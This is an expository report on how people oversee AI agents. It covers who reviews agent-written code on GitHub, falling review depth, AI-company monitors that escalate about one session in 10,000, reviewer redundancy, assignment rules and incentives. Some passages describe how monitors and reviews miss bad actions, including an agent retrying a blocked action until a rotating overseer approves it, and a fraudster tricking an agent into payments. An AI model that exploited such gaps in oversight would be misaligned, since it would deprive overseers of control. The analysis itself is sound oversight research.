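Finally, the company can let the 480 waiting cases through without human review. This clears the seniors' backlog and keeps their share of the reviews at a third, but nobody examines two thirds of the hard cases. Many software teams already seem to do something similar. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a New Relic study in which most teams said they often release AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

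Skipping review doesn't necessarily save experts' time. In the same study, engineers who keep systems running reported spending up to a third of their week sorting out and rewriting AI-generated code that had been released unchecked. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it benefits if people believe that problems appear after release. But if the pattern is real, work can become concentrated among experienced staff even when reviews don't, because experienced staff fix the problems after release.

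## What has been observed so far

We can't tell from arithmetic alone whether a growing volume of agent actions concentrates oversight in fewer people, because that depends on how scarce skilled reviewers are and who has the authority to decide. The best evidence so far comes from software projects on GitHub, which keeps a public record of who proposed, commented on and approved each change. An ideal study would follow the same projects for several years and measure how evenly people shared the reviews as agents proposed more of the changes. Most researchers have instead measured how many changes get any review, or how much reviewing an average person does. Their results help in judging coverage and load, but both can change a lot while people share the work as evenly as before.

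### Experienced developers after Copilot's launch in 2021

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, before there were coding agents to oversee. Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed, and the programmer decided what to keep. The launch is still informative because Copilot reduced the effort of writing code but not of checking it.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) estimates Copilot's effect on people who worked on Microsoft's open-source projects. GitHub endorsed the Copilot preview for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as Java and C++. The study compares 1,186 contributors who used the endorsed languages with 513 who used the others. It measures how each group's activity changed from the year before the launch to the year after, and uses the difference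 between the two changes as the estimate of Copilot's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot.

The most active quarter of contributors made 19 percent fewer commits (saved sets of edits) and reviewed 6.5 percent more proposed changes. The least active quarter made 43.5 percent more commits and proposed 17.7 percent more changes. Proposals also needed slightly more revision before projects accepted them. If scarce skill were the bottleneck, one would expect this pattern of many people producing more code and a few experts spending more of their time checking it.

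The shift in reviewing was small, though. A core contributor did about 166 reviews a year before the launch and about 10 more a year afterwards. If core contributors did 70 percent of all reviews before the launch and everyone else did the same number as before, the core contributors' share would rise to just over 71 percent.

The evidence for those extra reviews is also weaker than the evidence for the fall in commits. The main comparison between core and other contributors found a difference in reviewing that is significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot either, and chose Microsoft's projects because their contributors were more likely to have early access. They warn that maintenance is falling on a "shrinking pool" of experts, but they measured how much work each person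 did, not how many experts there were.

### Who checks agents' changes

A coding agent can write a whole change to a project's code and propose it by opening what GitHub calls a pull request. If the project accepts the proposal, someone merges the change. Three studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how often people check agents' changes.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that no other person had commented on or reviewed 79 percent of the merged changes that people made with an agent's help, compared with 19.8 percent of the changes that people made alone. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' changes got a review slightly more often than people's changes in the same projects, 71.1 percent of the time compared with 65.5 percent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal,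 Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, while the rate for people's changes stayed at about 14 percent.

All three results can be right, because the researchers used different definitions of an author and of a review, and studied different projects at different times.

The results depend heavily on who counts as a change's author. Gao and colleagues' 79 percent covers changes opened from a personal account. By contrast, when the agent had its own account, only 1.3 percent of changes closed without a comment or review from a person. Some of this gap may come from how comments are classified. If a user asks an agent for a change and then comments on the result, the comment counts as the author's if the change was opened from the user's account, but as an outsider's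 if it was opened from the agent's.

Agarwal and colleagues examined the full history of 2,860 projects and recorded who took part in the discussion of each merged change. The table shows the average across projects over the whole period, so it includes the early months, when most changes by agents went unreviewed.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
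| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the user who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's depends on how the user who started the agent is counted. If that user counts as an independent reviewer, about 66 percent of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48 percent of people's. If the user counts as the author, the figure for agents' changes drops to about 25 percent.

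It makes sense to count the user as an overseer when measuring coverage, because the user can reject the change. But users are checking work they requested and often want finished, so they don't provide the second opinion a colleague would. People can also join a discussion of a change without examining the code. Duma and colleagues found that 26 percent of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on people's changes.

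Duma and colleagues also count reviews by software, which explains most of the apparent contradiction with Gao and colleagues. Software was the only reviewer for 58 percent of the agents' reviewed changes and 53 percent of the people's. A person took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of all the agents' changes and 30.8 percent of all the people's. These last two figures are low partly because Duma and colleagues treated a change without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it.

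How often a person took part varied more with the choice of projects than with whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Duma and colleagues' wider set of 33,596 changes written by agents includes projects with no human changes to compare. A person took part in only 15.9 percent of the changes in this set, about half the rate in the projects that allowed a comparison.

Who reviews the changes also varies by agent. Gao's and Duma's teams both used AIDev, a collection of changes proposed by agents that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. In AIDev, people alone reviewed about a third of the changes by Devin and Cursor, but only about a quarter of Claude Code's. Software alone reviewed about as many of OpenAI Codex's changes as people alone did. An average across all agents therefore depends heavily on which agent contributed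 the most changes.

Finally, review habits may have changed. The AIDev reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed date from January to July 2025, when agents were new to most projects. Agarwal and colleagues' figures for the middle of that year also show that most changes by agents went through without human review. Their later figures cover projects that had more time to adjust. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, still much shorter than the roughly eight hours for people's changes.

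Projects that left some changes unreviewed also seem to have been selective about which ones. They merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. For people's changes, the unreviewed share varied much less, from 8 to 14 percent depending on the type. Reviewing agents' bug fixes more often than their tests looks like a sensible use of limited reviewing time, because a mistake in a test usually does less immediate damage than one in the program itself, though a bad test can hide later errors.

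Gao and colleagues found that among contributors who had no code in a project before its first AI-assisted change, 87 percent of merged AI-assisted changes had no outside review, compared with 61 percent for the contributors who owned the most code. This remains puzzling, because one would expect newcomers to get more scrutiny. Practitioners told Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026) that they look for visible human involvement before spending time on a newcomer's AI-written change.

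But an outsider can't merge a change without the project's permission. Either someone with permission accepted the newcomers' changes without commenting, or many of the "newcomers" had permission themselves. Many probably did, because Gao and colleagues measured ownership just before a project's first AI-assisted change, so a colleague who joined the team a week later would count as having none. The average merge time of about four hours also fits people working on their own projects better than strangers waiting for approval.

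### Reviews that kept pace but grew thinner

The ten overseers in the example were assumed to be able to do only 1,200 reviews a day. In established AI projects, people have so far done more reviews as the number of changes grew, though they write fewer comments on each.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. Between March 2024 and June 2026, merged changes in their sample rose from about 18,000 to 51,000 a month. According to their monthly figures, the share that a person reviewed fell from 77 to 68 percent.

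Nearly all of that fall comes from a few accounts. Bodkin and colleagues classed 42 accounts as "fleet operators" because they used automation to merge at least 300 changes in a single quarter. In June 2026, people reviewed only 20 percent of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024. About 40 active fleet operators accounted for nearly two fifths of all unreviewed changes that month. Without fleet operators, the share of changes reviewed by a person would have fallen only from 78 to 77 percent. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

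The sample also grew as new projects started. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter of the study, merged changes rose by 40 percent between the same two months, and the share that people reviewed rose from 77 to 78 percent. In these projects, the share reviewed held steady even for fleet operators' changes, at about 44 percent in June 2026. People can therefore maintain review coverage when volume rises moderately. However, a 40 percent rise is much smaller than the hundredfold rise in the example, and changes with detectable AI involvement were still a minority.

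It is harder to tell what happened to the quality of these reviews. For changes with no detected AI use, the number of comments per thousand lines of code fell from 3.9 to 1.8. Changes with detected AI use received 1.4. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Comments per line fell partly because changes became longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per change therefore fell less, by roughly a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. That is close to the 22 percent fall that Yu and colleagues found as people gained experience reviewing agents' changes. In June 2026, changes with AI use also received about 1.1 comments each.

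A fall of a quarter is still worrying if each change contains more code to check. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and AI reviewers may make some of the routine comments that people used to make. To find out whether people miss more errors, researchers would need to plant known errors in the changes or trace later failures to the reviews that should have caught them.

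These results and those of Agarwal and colleagues can both be correct, despite their apparent conflict, because a project can start reviewing more of its agents' changes while each reviewer looks less carefully.

### Load on maintainers

Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They are often volunteers, so an automated reviewer that saves them time would be especially valuable. GitHub introduced one, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. It comments on a proposed change within minutes, but a maintainer still makes the final decision.

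Xu, Medappa and Tunc, who had also studied the 2021 launch, compared 689 maintainers who started using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who hadn't used it (*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, 2026). After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more changes, and the number of comments per change rose by about 14 percent.

Instant feedback from the review tool may encourage people to submit more proposals. Proposals from people jumped in the first month, then declined and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while proposals from automated accounts kept growing. The tool slightly sped up the merging of people's changes, but changes from automated accounts took longer to merge when it reviewed them.

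The study doesn't reveal much about AI agents, because accounts that run them produced only 1.7 percent of the changes. Most of the other automated accounts follow fixed rules to propose routine updates. Maintainers also chose when to start using the AI reviewer, and they might well have done so just as proposals began to pile up. In that case, some of the extra work would have arrived anyway. Xu and colleagues found similar results when they left out project owners' work on their own projects, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

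Even if the tool caused the whole increase, the load would have grown without necessarily becoming more concentrated. The maintainers in the study covered about as many projects as before. The 10 percent figure is an average, so the increase could have been much larger for a few people, but the published results don't show how it was distributed.

More proposals can also mean more time spent on work that is never merged. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 294 projects together received about 520 more proposals a week after AI adoption than they would have otherwise, or fewer than two a week for the average project. The share of one-time contributors' proposals that projects merged was 18 percent lower than expected. Maintainers have to spend time on rejected proposals too, and they can't expect one-time contributors to help in return by becoming regular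 reviewers.

Some projects have responded by inviting less work. Xu and colleagues cite the project behind cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The project used to pay people for reporting security flaws but stopped in January 2026, after AI-generated reports took up a lot of maintainers' time and led to few useful fixes. Naito recommends this kind of limit on incoming work. It protects the people who review reports, though it may also discourage someone who has found a serious flaw from reporting it.

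Scientific peer review faces a similar problem because it also relies on experts who are hard to replace. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 papers, and an AI system reviewed them within a day. Research that Xu and colleagues summarise found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, and that authors can raise their scores by having AI make superficial edits. If the same model writes the first review of every paper, one blind spot in that model can affect every paper, even if scientists share the remaining reviews evenly.

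### Monitoring inside AI companies

Open-source projects leave public records, but the companies that build AI use agents much more heavily and disclose less about who checks the agents' actions. In a rare disclosure in March 2026, OpenAI reported that its internal monitoring had screened tens of millions of coding sessions and sent about 1,000 to two human teams. At most about one session in 10,000 therefore went to people for review.

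Such low coverage is more likely to reflect how few sessions the monitor flagged than how many the teams could handle. If investigating a session took half an hour, 1,000 sessions would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. If the monitor was the limit, the system's safety depends mainly on how many serious cases the monitor failed to flag.

Two teams at OpenAI handle the cases that the monitor escalates. Oversight may be less concentrated than this suggests, because engineers who use the agents may also check their own sessions, and those checks wouldn't appear in the total. The number of teams also doesn't show how many people review the escalated cases.

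Accounts from inside AI companies suggest that users are checking agents' work less closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said that people at Anthropic now manage agents by exception, stepping in only when something seems to need attention. A few employees' statements can't establish what is typical, but these employees have first-hand experience of the most advanced tools.

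Anthropic has reported that, as of August 2026, its Claude models led 26 percent of its research and development work. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. That definition doesn't require the person to understand the result in detail. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people intervene in agents' work, which help measure reviewers' workload. But a company-wide average can't show whether the same few experts make most of the corrections.

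Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing understanding directly. Auditors would pick an important piece of work and ask the responsible team to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an essential part, the company would have to pause any release that relied on it. No AI company is known to have adopted such a rule. The test results would also show whether a team was passing every audit only because one person always knew the answers, which review logs don't show.

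### How people share the reviews

The data that Yu and colleagues used come closest to a measured distribution of reviews among reviewers. In these data, 2,494 people wrote 16,895 reviews of agents' changes. Sixteen percent of them, or 400 people, had each reviewed at least ten changes, and this group wrote 68 percent of the reviews. Within the group, 52 people wrote at least 50 reviews each. The 2,094 people outside it averaged fewer than three.

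These numbers imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.52, which is the value if everyone within each of the two groups did the same amount. The team in which two of ten overseers did 70 percent of the reviews had a Gini of 0.50, so at first sight the work of reviewing agents is about as concentrated here as in that team.

The comparison is misleading because the figures pool people from many projects, which can exaggerate or hide concentration. They also leave out anyone who could have reviewed an agent's change but never did.

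It isn't clear that agents have much to do with this pattern either. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of people's changes in the same projects, and 1,851 people wrote 11,415 of them. That is 6.2 reviews per person, compared with 6.8 for agents' changes. These averages don't show how unevenly the reviews were spread, but they give no sign that far fewer people were reviewing agents' work. Before coding agents existed, a small core of reviewers also did most of the work in the projects that Hajari and colleagues studied.

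Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest one way that agents might spread reviewing among more people. On average, 40 percent of a project's merged agent changes had only one human reviewer, the user who started the agent. Those users resemble the 400 employees who each oversaw their own agents. But the results also suggest that reviews by a second person have grown only modestly. Most of the improvement in coverage came from reviewing changes that previously would have had no review, rather than from more people joining each review.

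This evidence suggests that agents and other AI tools are adding to reviewers' work and that people are commenting less on each change. The evidence that review is becoming more concentrated is much weaker. The study of Copilot's launch found a small effect in that direction, but it predates agents. Yu and colleagues' figures cover a single point in time, and the other studies report counts of changes or average workloads, without tracking how each person's share shifts. It would also be premature to conclude that concentration isn't happening, since a project could maintain its coverage by relying more and more on two overworked maintainers.

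GitHub's records would allow a more direct test. Researchers could calculate each project's effective number of reviewers every quarter and see whether it fell faster in projects where agents' share of the changes grew faster. They would need to do this both with and without the users who started the agents. Including those users would probably make reviewing look widely shared, because each of them checks different work. Excluding them would show how many other people still review changes, and whether a project would have anyone to provide a second opinion if its busiest maintainer left.

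## Dividing review among several people

Concentrated review isn't always a problem. A company with ten overseers could have good reasons to send every payment to the same two, even if all ten could review payments, and sharing the work more evenly could let more mistakes through.

### Reasons for and against relying on a few people

Experienced people tend to miss less. Researchers who summarise medical evidence have measured this. They screen long lists of abstracts for relevant studies, and colleagues can repeat the screening to count what they missed. *Paper 2: Performing rapid reviews* cites research in which experienced people working alone missed 3 percent of the relevant studies, while less experienced people missed 6 percent.

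A single reviewer can also notice patterns across cases. Suppose a fraudster tricks an agent into making ten payments of $900 to the same new account. Ten reviewers who each see one payment might all approve, but one reviewer who sees all ten would probably ask questions.

Consistency also matters, because an agent can retry a blocked action. If each overseer wrongly approves 20 percent of bad payments and each attempt goes to a different overseer, a bad payment has a 67 percent chance of being approved within five attempts. A single overseer who receives the same payment five times is likely to remember it.

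But relying on one person is risky for a company because the quality of the review depends on that person's ability. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that in earlier research, people who screened studies alone missed a median of 5 percent of the relevant ones, with a range from 0 to 58 percent.

Sharing the work makes a total failure less likely, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of misses. Suppose one overseer in ten can't recognise a payment to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed. On average, 10 percent of such payments will get through for this reason, whether one person reviews them all or ten people share them at random. But a company with a single reviewer has a one in ten chance of missing every one, while in a group of ten somebody will probably catch one early and can warn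 the others.

Overseers can also abuse their position. According to a database cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Someone who reviews payments alone could approve a fraudulent one without anyone else seeing it.

Giving more people authority can help or hurt, depending on what each can do with it. When ten people can each stop an agent, someone who abuses that power usually causes only a delay, but when each can approve payments alone, one dishonest person can commit fraud. If each overseer has a 1 percent chance of being dishonest, a team of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one who is. When every payment needs two signatures and honest signers read what they sign, fraud takes two dishonest people, and the chance that the team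 includes at least two is only about 0.4 percent.

### Two reviews of the same action

Suppose each reviewer catches half of the bad actions they review. If two people independently review the same actions, the second will catch half of what the first missed, so together they catch 75 percent. But the second person could review different actions instead. If 200 equally risky actions include 20 bad ones, two people who review the same 100 catch 7.5 bad actions on average, while two people who each review a different 100 catch 10.

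A second review of one action is worth more than a first review of another only if

risk of the first action × (1 − d) > risk of the other action

If reviewers catch half of bad actions, a second review of one action prevents more expected damage than a first review of another only when the first action is more than twice as risky, where risk is the chance that an action is bad multiplied by the damage it would do. If reviewers catch 80 percent, the action has to be more than five times as risky, because the first reviewer leaves little for the second to find. Assigning two reviewers to the same action therefore makes sense mainly for grave actions, such as deleting a production database, or when a team has time left after reviewing everything once.

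Two people can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of the bad actions are obvious, and each person catches 80 percent of those, while the other half are subtle, and each person catches 20 percent. One person catches half of all bad actions. Two people catch 96 percent of the obvious ones but only 36 percent of the subtle ones, or 66 percent overall. The second review adds 16 percentage points, instead of the 25 it would add if their mistakes were independent, so it is justified only if the action is about three times as risky as the alternative. Engineers have the same problem with backup parts, which rarely fail independently, as Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) point out in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, though a backup generally still makes failure less likely.

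Two people reviewing separately can catch nearly as much as they would if their errors were completely independent. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one screener missed 13.4 percent of relevant studies and two missed 2.5 percent. With completely independent errors, two would have missed 1.8 percent. But a pair uses about two and a half times as many hours as one person, rather than twice as many, presumably because its members also have to settle their disagreements.

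Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose, but the second check is seldom independent. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of required double checks, though only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most checks, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks didn't significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which observed nurses on children's wards, calls the process "performative at best". The nurses lacked time, and some saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose that had been right for several shifts.

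People may also put in less effort because they know that someone else is checking, which psychologists call *social loafing*. If this cut each person's detection rate from 50 to 29 percent, a pair would catch no more than one person working alone. To test for social loafing, Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither inspector searched less than people who worked alone. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors but also raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

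The results are less encouraging when two people watch a system at the same time. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people monitored automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant, a task closer to following an agent's work. People checked fewer decisions when they had a partner, and in one experiment the two partners together checked no more than one person did alone.

A company that wants two opinions on a database deletion should therefore have the second overseer decide before seeing the first overseer's verdict. This takes more time than a quick confirmation, which is another reason to use it for only a few actions.

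### When extra reviewers make a team worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that extra people can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) considers calls to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each new guard might be working with the attackers, just as each extra engine on an aircraft adds to the risk of a fire that destroys the plane. Guards may also do less because they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. A company that hires more overseers could face all three problems, for example by giving more people passwords that an attacker could steal, or by letting its agents make larger payments because more people are watching.

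Sagan illustrated the problem of guards who leave work to others with a model in which a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. As guards are added, the group's overall chance of stopping an attack eventually falls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each additional guard instead lowers every guard's chance by 15 percent of its current value, the decline nearly disappears.

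| Guards | Chance of stopping an attack, subtracting 15 points per added guard | Chance of stopping an attack, reducing by 15 percent per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn's version is more plausible, since few organisations would employ large guard forces if six guards were useless. But both versions suggest that the second person helps much more than the fourth. Bunn also thought that adding guards could make each one try harder. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay if they had enough colleagues to win. Similarly, an overseer whose queue is too long to clear might start reading carefully again once there were enough people to clear it.

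*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, infiltrators could make security fall as the guard force grew, and guards who left work to others made the decline worse. Managers' overconfidence didn't cause a decline by itself. The simulation assumed the mechanisms, so it shows that they could cause harm but not how strong they are in practice.

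The best evidence about reviewers who wait for one another comes from Meta, where engineers can ask a whole team to review a code change without naming anyone. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, randomly divided 12,500 engineers into two groups. In one group, whenever an engineer asked only a team, software also picked one person at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Changes in this group spent 11.6 percent less time in review. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time looking at each change, and changes that already had a named reviewer didn't take significantly longer. The experiment didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught, so it supports naming a reviewer only as a way to avoid delays.

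### Ways of assigning reviews

The simplest rule is to give each class of actions a named owner, who knows that the review is their job and gets to know the work. But when the owner is ill or busy, actions wait or go through unreviewed, so each owner needs a deputy who reviews often enough to stay competent.

Putting a different overseer in charge of payments every month trains such deputies, because several people learn to judge payments. It also means a dishonest reviewer can't count on seeing a particular payment. But each newcomer will probably miss more at first, and the same person may never see two parts of a fraud that unfolds over several months.

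Random assignment also stops anyone from picking a lenient reviewer, and it can correct biases in how people choose. Rigby and colleagues cite research at Google which found that authors selected men as reviewers more often than women. The drawback is that a randomly chosen reviewer may be less familiar with the work. Meta limited this problem by drawing only from the top three candidates. Random assignment among all ten overseers would send some database deletions to people who can't judge them.

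A company can also cap how many reviews each person does, which stops overloaded experts from rushing. But the cap creates a backlog, like the 480 hard cases a day that the two senior overseers in the earlier example couldn't reach, so the company also needs a rule for whether actions in the backlog wait or go ahead unreviewed.

Meta tried a gentler approach in another experiment, with 28,000 engineers. Its software listed five suitable reviewers for each change and moved busy ones down the list. In a test on past reviews, the recent workload of top-ranked reviewers fell by 73 percent, but in the experiment it fell by only 18 percent. When the software put someone unsuitable first because they had time to spare, engineers chose a name further down. Reviews didn't get faster either, although Microsoft had reported a gain of 14 to 21 percent from a similar system. Rigby and colleagues think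 the result casts doubt on Hajari and colleagues' simulations of more even workloads, because engineers can ignore a recommendation. An organisation that wants to reduce its experts' workload probably has to train other people or stop letting engineers choose their reviewers.

A second signature protects against both error and dishonesty, but it takes up reviewers' time. After reviewing each of the day's 960 or so irreversible actions once, the ten overseers have time to give only a quarter of them a second signature. Hospitals also have to choose what to double-check. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospital units, found that double checks during drug preparation detected errors better when staff limited them to high-risk drugs than when they checked every drug. The units may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the observation that nurses stop checking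 carefully when they have to double-check everything.

An organisation can also limit how much people submit. In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito proposes a more precise limit, based on reviewing effort estimated from features anyone can count, such as pages and references. People would wait longer once a queue is full. The limit ignores quality because judging it would take reviewers' time or depend on an AI model that might be wrong. In Naito's simulations, the limit delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Most of the simulations lost this advantage if the limit stopped working within about six years. Naito acknowledges that waiting can harm people with urgent submissions and that wealthy applicants can pay their way around limits.

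Other proposals try to predict which changes will take the most effort to review. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 changes written by agents. The fifth of changes that the model ranked highest included 69 percent of those that later drew the most reviews and comments. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex changes submitted without a plan. This could save maintainers time, but the model predicts how much discussion a change will attract, not whether it contains errors, and a small change can still delete a database. A size limit also penalises large changes that a project needs, so they recommend exceptions for changes linked to a known problem.

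A company that runs its own agents would find it easier to run fewer of them or give them less to do, but it would then lose some of the work it bought them for.

### Asking submitters to do more of the work

A project can require each change to be easier to review when it is submitted, instead of limiting the number of changes. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78 percent of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. It asked how likely they were to accept, without requesting more explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

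| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for restructuring code, where a program can pass all its tests and still behave differently in an untested case. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship, because everyone answered about people's changes first and the question about AI-written changes put more emphasis on human explanation.

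Most respondents set conditions for starting a detailed review of an AI-written change. Two thirds wanted its tests to pass first, 57 percent wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19 percent said they applied the same criteria to every change, whoever wrote it. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, selected by 65 percent, was a vague, generic description written by AI. About half selected a missing test or a very large change that the author hadn't broken into parts.

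Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without a reason, evidence that it works or someone responsible for it. One respondent called AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour" unfair and unsustainable. Asking the author to explain the change saves time overall if the author already knows why it is needed, because a reviewer would have to work that out from the code. It saves much less time if the author doesn't understand the change and must learn the code first.

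An AI model can also write the explanation, so a polished description no longer shows that anyone understands the change. This may be why respondents cared more about how newcomers behaved during the review. Eighty-two percent gave a lot of weight to a professional response to initial feedback, and 81 percent to evidence of testing, compared with 23 percent for an active GitHub profile. Some also proposed asking for evidence suited to the danger, such as a plan for undoing a database change. But reviewers need time to read this evidence, and honest newcomers have to do more work before anyone helps them.

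Many projects have written similar demands into their rules. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps a reviewer see where to be careful, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation or tests.

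Projects' rules seem harsher than individual reviewers' preferences. In a later study of 281 policies, the most common countermeasure was to close unwanted proposals. Rahman and colleagues asked about newcomers who seemed to have submitted an AI-written change with no intention of staying involved. Only 13 percent of respondents would close the proposal if it looked like unedited AI output, and more than half would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Busy projects may not have time for that conversation, or respondents may have described themselves as more patient than they are.

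## What it means for an overseer to have a stake

An overseer has a *stake* in an agent's action if they personally stand to gain or lose from how it turns out. For example, an employee has a large stake in a command that might delete their own files. A stake can give a reviewer a reason to read closely. A company that assigns a reviewer to every action can still get careless reviews, because being assigned doesn't provide that reason.

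| Kind of stake | Example | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering the harm | The agent may expose the overseer's own data | Looking for that harm, but not for harm to others |
| Owning the result | A shopkeeper keeps the profit on orders an agent places | Weighing mistakes against delays |
| Legal liability | The overseer may have to pay for damage | Blocking anything doubtful |
| Reputation | Colleagues find out who approved a disastrous command | Catching mistakes that others will notice |
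| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for each planted case caught | Reading closely |
| Pay for speed or approval | A fee for each item, or a bonus for finished tasks | Approving quickly |

The fee in the last row isn't strictly a stake in the outcome, because a contractor who earns $2 a review gets it whether the payment they approved was sound or fraudulent. The table includes it because contractors paid per review earn less per hour when they take longer on each one.

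Liability often falls on someone other than the person who clicked "approve". *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US law can hold whoever delegated a task liable for negligent supervision. The person or organization that delegated it may be the overseer's employer.

Economists usually recommend giving a stake to the person who does the work, such as a commission for a sales representative. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that such incentives will work on AI agents, and Gabison and Xian point out that using them would require knowing what "motivates" an agent. The remaining option is to give the stake to the people who review the work.

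*Independence* is freedom from the interests and pressure of the people whose agents one reviews, and it is separate from having a stake. Users who approve their own agents' actions have a stake but no independence, while an inspector on a fixed salary from a regulator can be independent and have almost no stake. Pressure can also give a reviewer a stake in keeping quiet, as when an engineer expects to lose a promotion for stopping the boss's agent. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a monitor who may face retaliation for reporting what they know.

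### When careful review pays

Overseers who care only about their own interests will review an action carefully if

s · p · Δd · H > c

Here s is the share of the loss that the overseer bears, p is the chance that the action is bad, and H is the harm a bad action does. Δd is how much a careful look raises the chance of catching a bad action compared with a glance, and c is the time and effort the careful look takes the overseer.

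Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and does $10,000 of damage. A glance catches 10 percent of bad actions and a careful look catches 80 percent, so Δd is 0.7. On average, a careful look then prevents 0.001 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $7 more damage per action than a glance. If it takes three minutes and the overseer's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs $3. Careful review is worthwhile for everyone taken together, but the overseer gains from it only if they bear more than 3/7 of the loss, about 43 percent. An overseer who bears a tenth of the loss would spend $3 worth of time to avoid an average loss of 70 cents.

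The overseer's decision depends on what they believe p to be, not on its true value. Someone who thinks only one action in 10,000 is bad would expect a careful look to save 70 cents, even if they bore the whole loss from a bad action.

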